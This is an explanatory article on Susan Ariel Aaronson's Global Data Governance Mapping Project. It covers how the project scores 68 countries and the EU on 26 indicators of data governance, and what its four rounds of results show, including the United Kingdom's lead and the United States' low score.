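# Susan Ariel Aaronson's Global Data Governance Mapping Project

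## What the project is and how it began

The Global Data Governance Mapping Project is a research project at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. Its researchers record how 68 countries and the European Union govern data: which laws, strategies, public bodies and international commitments each government has for controlling, protecting and sharing it. They then use this record to score each government out of 100. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a research professor of international affairs, runs the project from the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub (the Hub), a non-profit institute affiliated with the university's Elliott School.

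According to the Elliott School of International Affairs, Aaronson and Thomas Struett created the Hub to educate policymakers and the public about data-driven change and to research how governments handle it. The Hub dates from 2019. Aaronson had previously worked on international trade, and the project has included trade agreements on data flows among the means of governing data from the beginning. In George Washington University's *Data Governance Mapping Project Finds Most Countries Struggle to Govern Data* (2022), the researchers argue that weak data governance has large consequences for how governments handle data-driven technologies, including artificial intelligence.

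### What data governance means

Data governance here means the strategies, laws, institutions and processes by which a government controls, protects and shares data. People easily confuse it with data management, the work an organisation does to keep its own records accurate, secure and easy to find. A hospital's decision about which nurses may open a patient's file is data management, whereas a parliament's decision about what any hospital may do with patients' files is data governance. Aaronson, Struett and Zable mention this confusion in their 2021 report on the first round of scoring, *DataGovHub Paradigm for a Comprehensive Approach to Data Governance*, and add that data governance has no single agreed definition.

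The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies that does much of the international work on data policy, has used several definitions of data governance. The Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub's *Global Data Governance Mapping*, a notice from May 2021, gives an OECD definition that lists instruments: principles, policies, standards, laws, regulations and agreements for controlling, managing, sharing, protecting and extracting value from data. By that autumn, Aaronson and colleagues were citing a newer OECD definition based on an aim, which was to guide governments on getting the most benefit from all types of data while protecting the rights of people and organisations. In a 2022 guide, the OECD widened the term again to cover "diverse arrangements", including technical ones, that affect data at any point from creation to deletion, so an encryption standard could now qualify as data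 governance.

Aaronson (2024), in *Data Governance Is Not Ready for AI*, gives two more definitions of data governance. The World Bank divides it into four tasks: planning strategy, developing rules and standards, building ways to secure compliance, and producing the evidence needed to deal with new problems. A 2020 United Nations definition covers policies and regulations, leadership to coordinate institutions, national strategy, a healthy "data ecosystem" and the streamlining of data management. The World Bank counts enforcement among its tasks, while the UN definition does not mention it by name and instead includes data management. This difference is relevant to the project because its researchers record whether a country has a data protection authority but collect nothing on how well that authority enforces the law.

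Part of the difficulty is that data, as Aaronson points out, can be both a good and a service, an import and an export, a company's asset and a public good. A trade negotiator, a privacy regulator and a statistician may each see something different to govern in the same database. International talks have not settled the matter. In June 2026, a UN working group with 27 state and 27 non-state members still had the first draft of a progress report on its agenda, according to UNCTAD's *6th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance* (2026).

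The Hub's researchers therefore wrote their own definition. They call data governance comprehensive when it is "systemic and flexible" and covers the various ways people use data, including for purposes other than the original one. This wording is too loose to distinguish one country from another. The project's working definition is its list of 26 indicators, the yes-or-no items of evidence that the researchers look for in each country.

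Personal data concern an identifiable person; the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub gives birthdates as an example on its home page. Public data are data that a government holds or releases, such as a census. Proprietary data are a business's confidential information, such as its payroll. These categories overlap, so one dataset can easily fall under two sets of rules. A payroll belongs to the company but also contains personal data about its employees, and a census is compiled from millions of personal records.

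To keep the project manageable, Aaronson and colleagues left out financial data, intellectual property, research data, government statistics, digital infrastructure and cybersecurity. Leaving out government statistics looks odd given the census example. The researchers check whether a government has a law or a website for opening up its data, but not the rules its statisticians work under.

### The desk study of 2020

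The team began from an argument by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web. According to the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub's *The Global Data Governance Mapping Project*, he argued that the internet depends on the choices people make about data, so the policies behind those choices should be coherent, interoperable, accountable and built on trust. But the researchers wrote that "we know little" about how countries govern data, even though people collect, share and trade it more than any other good or service.

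In 2020 the team studied 51 countries and the EU, using documents rather than fieldwork. Their questionnaire had separate questions on personal, public and confidential business data, and a set on international agreements. To keep the work manageable, they counted only acts that bind government bodies, namely laws, regulations, directives and executive orders. They excluded national strategies and codes of ethics, even prominent ones.

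Almost every government in the sample had laws or regulations for all three types of data, and almost every one took part in a trade agreement governing data that crosses borders. They had done less on newer questions. Many were only starting to write rules for data sharing, which lets several organisations use the same data, and many had barely begun to consider whether rights over data belong only to individuals or also to groups.

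The Hub announced the study on 5 May 2021 and planned a policy brief to go with it. The team cautioned that "what is right for Mali may not be right for Brazil." They also wrote that countries trying to govern data effectively encourage sharing among the organisations that control data and involve the public in their plans. The desk study could not test this opinion, because a government can consult the public at length without its laws showing it.

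### From a list of laws to a metric

After publishing the study, the researchers concluded that their method had given them an incomplete view of data governance. They reasoned that data governance changes with technology, public demands and officials' expertise, and that a survey of binding law covers only part of that change. A government may have written a data strategy, adopted an ethics code for its own use of data, set up a coordinating office and asked citizens for comments, and a search for binding acts could miss most of these steps. The researchers also wanted to be able to include problems such as algorithmic discrimination, where an automated system treats some groups of people worse than others.

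In 2021 the Hub's researchers designed a metric. They first drew on Alfred Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1962), a history of large industrial companies, for ideas about how organisations change their plans and structure in response to events. They then looked at two established measures of government, the World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators and the Ibrahim Index of Governance. The World Bank defines governance as the traditions and institutions through which a country exercises authority, while the Ibrahim Index defines it as the provision of the public goods and services that citizens have a right to expect. The Hub's metric is much closer to the World Bank's definition, since it records rules and institutions rather than what citizens get from them. The researchers also reviewed four indexes of open data and official statistics before settling on six attributes, or dimensions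 of government action, and dividing the 26 indicators among them.

One drawback of the new method is that a nonbinding charter can now earn a country credit, as a statute does. Another is that it barely covers proprietary data. The desk study included direct questions about confidential business data, but Aaronson and colleagues admit that the metric covers such data only "indirectly", through rules on decision-making by algorithm. *Susan Aaronson*, a profile by the think tank ITIF, credits the Hub with mapping the governance of public, proprietary and personal data, which describes the 2020 study better than the scores. The remark about Mali and Brazil is also in some tension with using a single list of indicators for every country, although the authors expect the list to change as the field does.

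The Hub calls the result the world's first metric of comprehensive data governance. The claim depends on the word "comprehensive", because others were already tracking parts of the subject. The researchers checked their findings against the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf's analysis of data protection laws, the OECD's inventory of digital trade rules and the University of Lucerne's map of digital trade agreements. Their contribution was to combine such parts in one framework and cover the same governments throughout.

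### Four rounds and three starting dates

The team has since scored countries in four rounds.

| Stage | Made public | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Desk study of binding law | May 2021 | 51 countries and the EU |
| First round of scoring | Autumn 2021 | 51 countries and the EU |
| Second round | July 2022 | 68 countries and the EU |
| Third round | 2023 | 68 countries and the EU |
| Fourth round | June 2024 | 68 countries and the EU |

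The team had planned a somewhat bigger expansion. In January 2022, *Elliott School researchers updating international data governance map*, an article in the university's student newspaper, the GW Hatchet, reported that new grants would pay for 19 more countries, for a total of 70, and that eight more indicators were coming. It also reported a worry within the team that extra indicators would make a country's overall performance harder to assess. In the end, the researchers stopped at 68 countries, and the total number of indicators stayed at 26.

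The second and third rounds are the easiest pair to compare, because the researchers changed neither the countries nor the method between them. But Zable, Struett and Aaronson warn in *Global Data Governance Mapping Report*, their account of the third round, that they had less than a full year of new data, having finished the second update only in the fall of 2022. A country that shows no change between those two rounds may not have had time to pass anything. The fourth round came out in June 2024, and in March 2025 the Hub asked for public comment on revising the indicators with AI in mind.

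Sources date the project's beginning to 2019, 2020 or 2021, and each year belongs to a different event. The Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub dates from 2019. Aaronson's 2024 essay dates the research on 68 countries to the years from 2019 to 2022, and the Hub's *Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's Data Governance Mapping Consultation* puts the creation of the metric in 2019, already with 68 countries. The consultation's account cannot be right, since the researchers designed the metric in 2021 and reached 68 countries in 2022. The desk study took place in 2020, the year Zable and colleagues give for the project's beginning. In 2021 the Hub published the study, which The GW Hatchet treats as the launch, and then built the metric. The newspaper's "third phase", the one with more countries, is the second round of scoring.

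### The team, its money and its readers

Struett was the Hub's director of research. Adam Zable started as a fellow and later became its director of emerging technology. Both were part of the small team behind the project, and they wrote the first three reports with Aaronson, with help from research assistants. For the first round, the team hired two outside experts to fill gaps in its knowledge of languages and policy: Henry Gao of Singapore Management University for China, and Carolina Aguerre of the University of Duisburg-Essen for Latin America.

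The mapping takes considerable work for a group of that size. With 26 indicators, assessing 51 countries and the EU takes 1,352 yes-or-no judgements, and assessing 68 countries and the EU takes 1,794. In the first round, the researchers searched in each country's official language, and several reviewers double-checked the evidence for every indicator.

Three funders paid for the early work. IDEA 2030, a research initiative at Tufts University's Fletcher School, contributed with money from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. The other two were at George Washington University: the Institute for Data, Democracy, and Politics, and a centre for international business education that draws on US government funds. Foundations such as Ford and Minderoo have supported the Hub's research more broadly. "We are doing okay, but fundraising for this kind of thing is hard," Aaronson told The GW Hatchet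 in 2022. The map needs continued funding to stay current, and after the first round the plan was to update it every year.

Aaronson and colleagues wanted the project to give researchers an organised way into the subject and evidence for further work, show policymakers how their country compared with others, and help citizens "prod local officials to do more." The team also hoped to spot new problems early, along with the governments already tackling them, and to persuade people that governing data is now an ordinary duty of the state.

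The project has reached some of those readers. Political scientists can find the scores in the University of Gothenburg's catalogue of country data, where QoG's *Global Data Governance Mapping* lists the total and each of the six attributes as variables for statistical work. Aaronson planned study groups in 2022 with trade officials from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. Angie Raymond, who directs a programme on data management and information governance at Indiana University, praised the project's website for using little academic jargon. Policymakers can only partly judge from the project whether their country governs data well. The authors encourage readers to compare countries, but they do not intend the scores as a ranking of quality or effectiveness.

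## How a country is scored

The researchers look for 26 items of evidence for each country and mark each item 1 if they find it or 0 if they don't. They turn these marks into a percentage for each of the six attributes, and the country's score is the mean of the six percentages. The arithmetic is simple, but the team first had to make harder judgements about which 26 items to include and when a law or document should count.

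### Choosing the attributes and indicators

The team chose the six attributes first and then looked for evidence of each. Aaronson and colleagues describe this work as both inductive and deductive. They scanned the documents that governments had published about data to see which kinds might serve as indicators. They also started from the attributes, asked what else could count as evidence, and checked whether any government had it. They dropped some candidates, such as strategies for cybersecurity and smart manufacturing, because these did not focus on governing data and many did not mention data at all. The team also got comments from outsiders, including Aart Kraay, who co-wrote the methodology behind the Worldwide Governance Indicators.

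The list for the first round, in 2021, was as follows.

| Attribute | What the government does | Indicators in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Plans for different uses of data | Data strategy; data strategy for public administration; federal guidelines for private-sector data sharing; AI strategy |
| Regulatory | Builds a legal regime for data | Data protection law; open data law; freedom of information act; right of data portability; protection from automated decisions |
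| Responsible | Considers ethics, trust and human rights | Data charter; data ethics framework for the public sector; AI ethics framework; trust framework for digital identity |
| Structural | Changes its own institutions | Data protection body; open data portal; body for open data; body for data governance in the public sector; body for international data affairs |
| Participatory | Informs the public and asks for comment | Consultation on personal data; consultation on public data; advisory body of experts on data ethics; advisory body of experts on the social effects of data-driven change |
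| International | Joins shared efforts to set rules | Open Government Partnership; Convention 108+; OECD AI Principles; binding trade agreements that cover data flows across borders |

A freedom of information act lets people request documents, while an open data law requires the government to publish its data by default. Data portability is a person's right to move their data from one service to another. According to The GW Hatchet, a data charter is a formal statement in which a government recognises its responsibility to uphold principles of data governance. Convention 108+ is the Council of Europe's updated treaty on personal data. Members of the Open Government Partnership pledge to govern openly.

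### Finding and marking the evidence

The researchers searched in official languages using general-purpose search engines, and used free online translation services to keep the results consistent. Gao and Aguerre covered China and Latin America.

A country received a 1 if it had an indicator "in full" and a 0 otherwise. Bangladesh had just issued a draft data protection law when the team was writing its first report, so it stayed at 0. The researchers said they would change the mark if the law passed and met their criteria. Saudi Arabia approved a data protection law in September 2021, too late for the first round.

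### The formula, and the United Kingdom's 89.17

Two lines of arithmetic turn the marks into a score:

- attribute score = 100 × indicators met ÷ indicators in the attribute
- total score = sum of the six attribute scores ÷ 6

Australia, for instance, had three of the four indicators for the "responsible" attribute in 2021 and lacked only a data charter, so it scored 75.

The United Kingdom had the highest total that year, 89.17. A missing indicator lowers an attribute's score by 25 points if the attribute has four indicators and by 20 if it has five. The total falls by a sixth of that, which is 4.17 or 3.33 points. The UK's total was 10.83 points below 100, which is only possible if it lacked one indicator in a four-indicator attribute and two in five-indicator attributes.

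The country profile in the 2021 report shows where the gaps were. Parliament had not made open-by-default data a matter of law, which left a hole in the regulatory attribute. The UK also did less well on the structural and participatory attributes, and it was the only country with all four responsible indicators. In the order of the table above, its attribute scores must therefore have been:

(100 + 80 + 100 + 80 + 75 + 100) ÷ 6 = 89.17

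So the UK met 23 of the 26 indicators. India, at the other end of the scale, scored 26.7, which corresponds to seven indicators, four worth 4.17 points each and three worth 3.33.

### Equal attributes, unequal indicators

Aaronson and colleagues weighted the indicators equally within each attribute because they considered each one essential. They also weighted the six attributes equally in the total because they considered all six vital and interdependent. As a result, an indicator counts for less of the total if its attribute contains more indicators. Suppose two countries each met 20 of the 26 indicators in 2021. The first would score 75 if its six gaps were all in attributes with four indicators, and the second would score 80 if its gaps were all in attributes with five. If all 26 indicators had equal weight, each would be worth 3.85 points and the two countries would tie.

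Averaging is also hard to reconcile with the idea that every indicator is essential. In 2021, a government with no data protection law could more than make up the missing 3.33 points by publishing an AI strategy, which earned 4.17.

The team sometimes counted a modest document as an AI strategy or ethics framework. For India's AI strategy, they cite a discussion paper from NITI Aayog, the government's policy institute. For the UK's AI ethics framework, they cite a report by NHSX, a digital unit for England's health service. Neither mark is plainly wrong, since a government can set out a real strategy in a discussion paper. Still, each document added more to its country's score than a statute on personal data would have. The researchers set the weights by judgement alone, and they acknowledge that they had not done an empirical analysis of the data.

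### A different list from 2022

The team changed the list of indicators for the second round. The Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub last updated its dataset in the catalogue of Gothenburg's Quality of Government Institute in July 2022. The dataset still has 26 indicators, but the Hub divided them differently among the attributes.

| Attribute | Indicators in 2021 | Points each | Indicators in the later list | Points each |
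|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | 4 | 4.17 | 4 | 4.17 |
| Regulatory | 5 | 3.33 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Responsible | 4 | 4.17 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Structural | 5 | 3.33 | 4 | 4.17 |
| Participatory | 4 | 4.17 | 3 | 5.56 |
| International | 4 | 4.17 | 5 | 3.33 |

Only the regulatory list stayed essentially the same. Guidelines on data sharing moved from the strategic attribute to the responsible one, and a strategy for data in "emerging digital ecosystems" took their place. "Responsible AI initiatives" replaced the AI ethics framework. The team dropped the international data affairs body from the structural attribute and added the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, to the international one. That addition is a little surprising because the team had excluded cybersecurity from the project's scope the year before. The team left out two ideas from the 2021 report, a national cloud architecture and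 a public feedback portal.

The participatory attribute changed most. Its three later components, listed in QoG's *Data Governance Participatory Indicator*, are public consultation on data, government response to consultation, and a multistakeholder advisory body. Under the 2021 list, governments earned points for consulting the public, but the researchers admitted that they could not tell how far officials had listened. The new indicator for government response deals with part of that problem. It is worth 5.56 of the 100 points, more than any indicator on the 2021 list, and very few governments meet it.

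Because of these changes, a country's total could move between 2021 and 2022 even if its government did nothing. If a government lacked only an international data affairs body, its structural score would rise from 80 to 100, adding 3.33 points to its total. A government that belonged to all four international arrangements on the 2021 list, but not to the Budapest Convention, would lose 3.33 points. A government that had consulted the public on both personal and public data, but had no advisory body and never replied to comments, would have met two of four participatory indicators in 2021 and one of three in 2022, a loss of 2.78 points. These shifts are small, but several of the leading countries in 2021 were only a point or two apart.

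Totals from 2021 are therefore not directly comparable with later ones. Comparing single indicators that stayed the same, such as a freedom of information act, is safer. Zable and colleagues confirm that the second and third rounds used the same method. *Data Governance Mapping Project Year 4* (Aaronson, 2024) again reports 26 indicators and six attributes for the fourth round, but the items on the list may have changed.

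The scoring may change again. In its 2025 consultation, the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub asked whether it still needs Convention 108+ as an indicator. Dropping it without replacing it would raise the value of each remaining international indicator from 3.33 to 4.17 points.

### When a data protection law counts

The researchers count a personal data protection law only if it limits the government's use of personal data as well as companies' use. A law that restricts only companies scores 0 on this indicator, however strict it is.

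According to Aaronson and colleagues, China and Malaysia had laws of this kind in 2021, so under the rule neither should have received the 3.33 points. The report is slightly unclear on this because it introduces both laws as examples of how the 37 laws it counts "vary in scope". The United States has the opposite gap, with laws on how the government uses personal data but no comprehensive federal law for companies.

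India scored 26.7 in 2021, and the summary of the first report by Aaronson and colleagues ranked it 42nd. Its politicians had been debating a data protection bill since 2019, and the bill contained large exceptions for the central government. The rule did not lower India's score that year, because an unpassed bill would have scored 0 anyway, but it meant the law might still not count after it passed.

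India's Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The Act covers the state, though on easier terms than companies. PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* (2023) explains that public bodies may not need a person's consent to process data for permits, licences, benefits and services. Indian Kanoon's *Section 17(2) in The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) shows that the central government may also exempt any state body it names from the whole Act, on grounds such as national security and public order. ELP's *Government Exemptions and the Balance between Privacy and State Interests* (2026) argues that this leaves people whose data an exempt body handles in a "regulatory vacuum", with no rights under the Act and no recourse to the new Data Protection Board. It adds that the detailed rules India issued in 2025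 do not narrow the power to exempt.

Either mark is defensible under the Hub's rule as the 2021 report words it. The Act binds public bodies until the government exempts them, which favours a 1, but the exemptions are of the same kind that Aaronson and colleagues objected to in the bill.

The Act's timing also makes India hard to score. The fourth round came out in June 2024, when India had passed the law but nobody yet had to obey it. Latham & Watkins' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs. the GDPR* dates the Act's procedural parts, including the Board, to 13 November 2025 and expects the main duties to apply by 12 May 2027. The researchers' remark about Bangladesh suggests that passing a law is enough, but their later definition of the regulatory attribute requires rules to be "mandatory, binding, and enforceable", which the Act was not in 2024.

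On the later list, the law is worth 3.33 points and a data protection body 4.17, so India could gain up to 7.5 points or none from the same statute, depending on which reading is used.

### The limits the authors admit

One of the weaknesses Aaronson and colleagues discuss is that they rely on governments' own websites for evidence about those governments, which they call an endogeneity problem. They reply that governments have little reason to misrepresent their policies, and that international commitments encourage governments to make rules in the open. Their examples include the commitments of the World Trade Organization and the Open Government Partnership, which had 32 members in the 2021 sample. This is a fair answer for laws, which governments normally publish and courts apply, but it is weaker for ethics charters and strategies, since a government can easily publish one and gain credit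 for it.

The researchers also cannot prove that something does not exist, so a 0 means only that they did not find it. Their remedy was to keep monitoring, invite corrections and revise the metric every six months, although elsewhere in the same report they promise yearly updates after the first. Missed evidence can only lower a score, and this probably most affects governments that put few documents online, which are often poorer.

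Another concern is bias, because the metric rewards public participation, accountability and human rights. The authors accept that their choice of indicators reflects their own values. A one-party state could run a strict and well-enforced data regime and still lose all 16.67 points for the participatory attribute. This preference did not push every authoritarian government to the bottom; in 2021, China scored higher than Hungary, Israel and Argentina. Readers who do not share the authors' values can look at the individual attributes instead of the total.

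The most serious limit is that the score does not measure effectiveness, and the authors have no comparable reply to this. They write that the indicators cannot show whether an ethical framework is "anything more than bluster", whether a new office does its job, or whether officials change a policy after hearing from the public. The later indicator on government responses helps with the last of these, but an idle privacy regulator still earns the same mark as a busy one. The project also leaves out some types of data, such as financial and research data, which narrows the score further.

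The authors advise readers not to treat the scores as a ranking, but their 2021 report makes that difficult by listing the 16 highest scores in order and placing the United States 18th. George Washington University's press office went further in *New Report Finds the U.S. Has A Lot of Catching Up* (2024), which opens with the finding that the country "ranks poorly" against others.

### The World Bank's alternative

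A few months before the Hub published its metric, the World Bank used a different method to measure many of the same things. *Mapping Data Governance Legal Frameworks Around the World* (Chen, 2021) presents the Bank's Global Data Regulation Diagnostic, which covers 80 countries. The Bank sent a questionnaire to more than 2,000 professionals and checked the roughly 300 responses, mostly from lawyers who specialise in the field, against the legal texts. The 37 questions fall into seven groups. Three concern "enablers", rules that help people use and share data, and four concern "safeguards", rules that protect people and businesses from misuse.

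The Bank's method differs from the Hub's mainly in assessing what the laws contain. Chen notes that most earlier surveys recorded only whether a country had a certain type of law. Much of the Hub's regulatory attribute does the same. The Bank's diagnostic gives partial credit. For example, one question lists six cybersecurity requirements for organisations that handle data, and a country earns a sixth of a point for each. Such a method could credit India's Act for some provisions but not others, whereas the Hub must score it 1 or 0.

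The Bank's approach is narrower because it covers only formal law and administrative requirements. It leaves out national strategies, ethics frameworks and whether a government consulted the public, which together make up a large part of the Hub's metric. It does not measure enforcement either. Chen averages the groups into one score for enablers and one for safeguards, but does not combine the two into a total for each country, to avoid creating a ranking.

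## What four rounds of scoring found

### What is common and what is rare

Most governments in the sample let people request official documents and run a website for open data, but few have written ethical rules for using data. In 2021, Aaronson and colleagues found that 92% of the governments they studied (51 countries and the EU) had a freedom of information act and 85% had an open data portal. Data protection laws, data protection bodies and AI strategies were each present in 71%, and 69% had consulted the public on personal data. They attributed the two highest figures to long public pressure for access to official information.

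In their report on the 2022 round, *Global Data Governance Mapping Project*, Struett, Zable and Aaronson found that most countries in the larger sample also had an information law, a portal, a data protection law and a public consultation. They also noted that more countries had joined trade agreements that let data flow freely across borders by default, with exceptions.

Ethical rules were much rarer. In 2021, 16 governments had an AI ethics framework. The authors call this a quarter of the sample, but it is closer to a third. They also calculated each attribute's share of all the evidence, adjusted for its number of indicators. Each share would have been 16.7% if governments had been equally active on all six attributes. The structural attribute had 23%, the regulatory 20.5% and the responsible only 6%. This means that the average country had nearly four times as large a proportion of the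 structural indicators as of the responsible ones, not that only 6% of countries had ethical rules.

### Who leads and who trails

The United Kingdom ranked first in every round. Australia, Germany, France and New Zealand joined it in the top five in the last three rounds, but in 2021 the Netherlands came fourth and New Zealand sixth. In its announcement of the 2024 results, George Washington University mistakenly says the same five countries led "for the fourth year in a row".

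| Place | 2021, with score | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Kingdom, 89.17 | United Kingdom |
| 2 | Germany, 84.17 | Australia |
| 3 | Australia, 84.17 | Germany |
| 4 | Netherlands, 80.83 | France |
| 5 | France, 79.17 | New Zealand |
| 6 | New Zealand, 78.33 | Spain |
| 7 | South Korea, 72.50 | Brazil |
| 8 | Ireland, 70.83 | Netherlands |
| 9 | Brazil, 70.83 | European Union |
| 10 | Finland, 68.33 | Canada |

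Spain is new because the team did not score it in 2021. The new list of indicators in 2022 may explain the Netherlands' drop. Otherwise the top of the table should be fairly stable, because parliaments seldom repeal a data protection law and a country therefore usually keeps its marks.

Ten of the 16 highest scores in 2021 belonged to European countries or the EU, partly because of EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, binds companies and most public bodies. It also gives people a right to data portability and some protection from automated decisions, and it requires each member state to have a data protection authority. Through the GDPR alone, a member state could therefore meet four indicators, worth 13.33 points on the 2021 list.

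Which countries rank lowest depends partly on which ones are in the sample. In 2021, Aaronson and colleagues described Iran, Ethiopia and Bangladesh as just beginning to govern data. A year later, George Washington University listed Egypt, Algeria, Botswana, Cuba and Tanzania, none of which the team had scored before, among the countries taking "baby steps". In a newsletter on the 2023 round, the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub named Egypt, Algeria, Botswana, Cuba and Iran as the lowest five.

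The university's 2024 announcement adds that citizens of the leading countries "can trust that, generally, their data is protected". The scores cannot support this claim because they do not measure enforcement.

### Brazil and Kenya

Brazil was the only country in the 2021 top 16 that the World Bank did not class as high-income. It did very well on the regulatory, structural and participatory attributes and much less well on the other three. Given that description, its total of 70.83 means it must have had all ten regulatory and structural indicators, which even the UK did not. Aaronson and colleagues credit Brazil with the first human rights law for the internet, the Marco Civil. Brazil had also set up a central committee to issue guidelines on data sharing between public bodies and to consult experts and the public. By 2024 it ranked seventh.

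In 2021, Kenya had a freedom of information act and a strong data protection law, which its legislators had designed to comply with the GDPR. It had no law making open data the default, and it did poorly on the structural, responsible, participatory and international attributes. It ranked 34th out of 52. A measure based only on whether a country had a privacy law would have put Kenya level with Germany. The project's metric is more informative here, since people need institutions to use the rights a law gives them.

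### Why richer countries score higher

In the 2022 round, Struett and colleagues found that high-income countries did more overall, particularly on the international and responsible attributes. Lower- and middle-income countries concentrated on regulation and structure, and did less to write strategies or ethical guidelines. In her summary of the 2024 round, Aaronson reported that middle-income countries had made progress but advanced industrial economies were still doing the most.

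Limited capacity is one explanation. Aaronson wrote in November 2024 that many developing countries struggle to implement the data laws they already have. But a shortage of money alone doesn't explain why poorer governments have tended to set up data protection authorities, which need lawyers, offices and a yearly budget, but not ethics frameworks, which a handful of officials can write in a few months. These governments may lack expertise in data ethics, or they may be responding to incentives from abroad. A country that wants to do digital business with Europe has good reason to pass a law like the GDPR, as Kenya did, but it gains little abroad by publishing a data charter.

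The Hub's 2023 newsletter suggests another explanation, that data governance "may not be a top priority in developing countries." That year's lowest five fit this quite well, because none of them is among the world's poorest countries. Ethiopia and Uganda are much poorer than any of the five but are not among them. In 2021, the United Arab Emirates, which clearly did not lack money, came 45th, below Kenya, the Philippines and Côte d'Ivoire.

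The choice of indicators probably also favours rich countries, most obviously in the international attribute. Three of the five international indicators on the Digital Trade & Data Governance Hub's later list come from organisations whose members are mostly European or mostly rich: Convention 108+ and the Budapest Convention from the Council of Europe, and the AI Principles from the OECD. Countries outside these organisations can sign up, but they had less say in the drafting. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, but joining it earns a country no points. Still, the three indicators are worth only 10 points together, so they can't explain most of the UK's lead over India, which was more than 60 points in 2021.

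In the World Bank's survey, which covered only formal rules, Chen also found that higher-income countries typically had more advanced rules, with significant gaps in every income group. So the Hub's list did not create the income pattern, though it probably exaggerates it.

### The United States

The United States is the clearest case of a rich country with a modest score. In 2021 it came 18th with 57.5 points, which corresponds to 15 of the 26 indicators. Its digital economy was then worth about $2 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of national output. The country did well on the strategic, structural and international attributes. Its main gaps were as follows:

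- It had no comprehensive federal law on companies' use of personal data, only laws for particular sectors.
- It had not issued a data charter, although it had published quite a few ethical guidelines on AI.
- It had no permanent advisory body with outside experts on data protection or on the effects of data-driven change.

The 2021 sample included every country in the G7, a group of large rich democracies, except Italy. The United States scored lowest of the six, about six points behind Canada and 32 behind the UK. In 2024, George Washington University still placed it far behind its G7 peers, despite its good marks for AI policy. The university named two indicators the country lacked, a federal data protection law and an agency devoted to protecting personal data. Whether the US lacks such an agency depends partly on how one is defined, since the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer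 protection regulator, acts against companies that misuse personal data, and the 2021 report cites it as an existing body with that job.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive federal privacy law as of early December 2026. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, describes three recent attempts. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act failed in 2022, and a bipartisan successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, launched in 2024, also failed. House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act in April 2026. In September, Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP, a privacy organisation, told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing such a law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

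The parties disagree mainly about whether a federal law should override state laws. By June 2026, 22 states had their own privacy laws, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). The SECURE Data Act would let people delete their data, correct it and opt out of its sale, and it would replace state laws on the same matters. Republicans argued at the hearing that businesses need a single standard and that residents of the other states have no protection. Democrats replied that the bill would stop Maryland from banning the sale of its residents' sensitive data and would take away Californians' right to have all data brokers delete their data in one step.

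This dispute exposes a weakness in the metric. The researchers score only national measures, so state laws earn the United States no points, but a federal law would add 3.33 points if the researchers accepted it. If the Democrats are right about the SECURE Data Act, the country's score could rise while some Americans lost protection. Even with those points, the United States would have scored below Canada in 2021. Its low score also reflects missing institutions and public participation, which a privacy law would not necessarily supply.

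A newer bill concerns the government's own use of data. *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (press release, 3 December 2026) presents amendments to the Privacy Act of 1974, which governs how federal agencies handle personal data. McClain Delaney accuses staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a Trump administration cost-cutting body that has since closed, of using loopholes in the Act to share sensitive records between agencies. Her bill would let courts order agencies to stop such sharing. Even if it passed, the United States would still lack a comprehensive data law for companies.

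### Consultation without a reply

Governments ask for comments on data policy far more often than they visibly act on them. In the 2021 round, Aaronson and colleagues found many consultations but could not measure whether citizens had commented or whether commenters held a range of views. In 2022, the first year with an indicator for government responses, Struett and colleagues found little evidence that policymakers revised policies after hearing public concerns. In 2024, according to the university, most governments had sought comments on at least one data initiative, but only four of the 68 countries and the EU had listened and responded, so at least one of the five leading countries had not.

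Most countries had advisory bodies by 2022, but Struett and colleagues found that the members came mainly from business, government and universities. The researchers recommended adding people who represent the broader public.

Aaronson thinks this matters because officials who don't hear from the public will have trouble anticipating problems such as discrimination or disinformation, and because it affects trust. Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, argue that people rely on AI systems without understanding how these use their data. If people see their data being misused, they may come to distrust both the systems and the officials who regulate them. Informing, consulting and involving citizens should make this less likely. *Missing Persons* builds on the project's data for 68 countries and the EU to examine how governments consulted on their national AI strategies, and concludes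 that they are missing a chance to build trust.

The project's scores do not show who takes part in consultations. Aaronson has examined this in separate case studies. The first, *Talking to a Brick Wall* (Aaronson, 2025), covers a US consultation on AI models that anyone can download. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) then compares that consultation with AI consultations in Australia and Colombia. Aaronson and Moreno picked countries that had published the comments they received, sorted the commenters into groups and looked for signs that the comments had changed policy.

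Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73. Colombia's science ministry allowed just over a week for comments, and more than half of the respondents were academics. The ministry published its final plan six days after the deadline and kept the structure and content of the draft. In the United States, individuals submitted 74% of the comments, and a third of these individuals were anonymous. Aaronson and Moreno describe the American respondents as insiders, but that is hard to establish with so many anonymous comments.

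Aaronson and Moreno judge that none of the three governments was responsive. This seems right for the United States, whose report mentioned the consultation without showing how comments had influenced it. It seems harsh on Australia, which published a response matching public concerns to planned measures and set up a temporary expert group on AI after submissions had asked for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno record all of this but reserve "responsive" for governments that change policy because of comments. By that standard, a government that carefully considers an objection and rejects it for good reasons is as unresponsive as one that never reads it.

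Published documents also don't fully show what officials did. Colombia's ministry told the authors by email that its technical team had analysed the comments and included relevant ones in the final plan. The unchanged text gives good reason to doubt this, but outsiders cannot be sure just by comparing two versions of a document.

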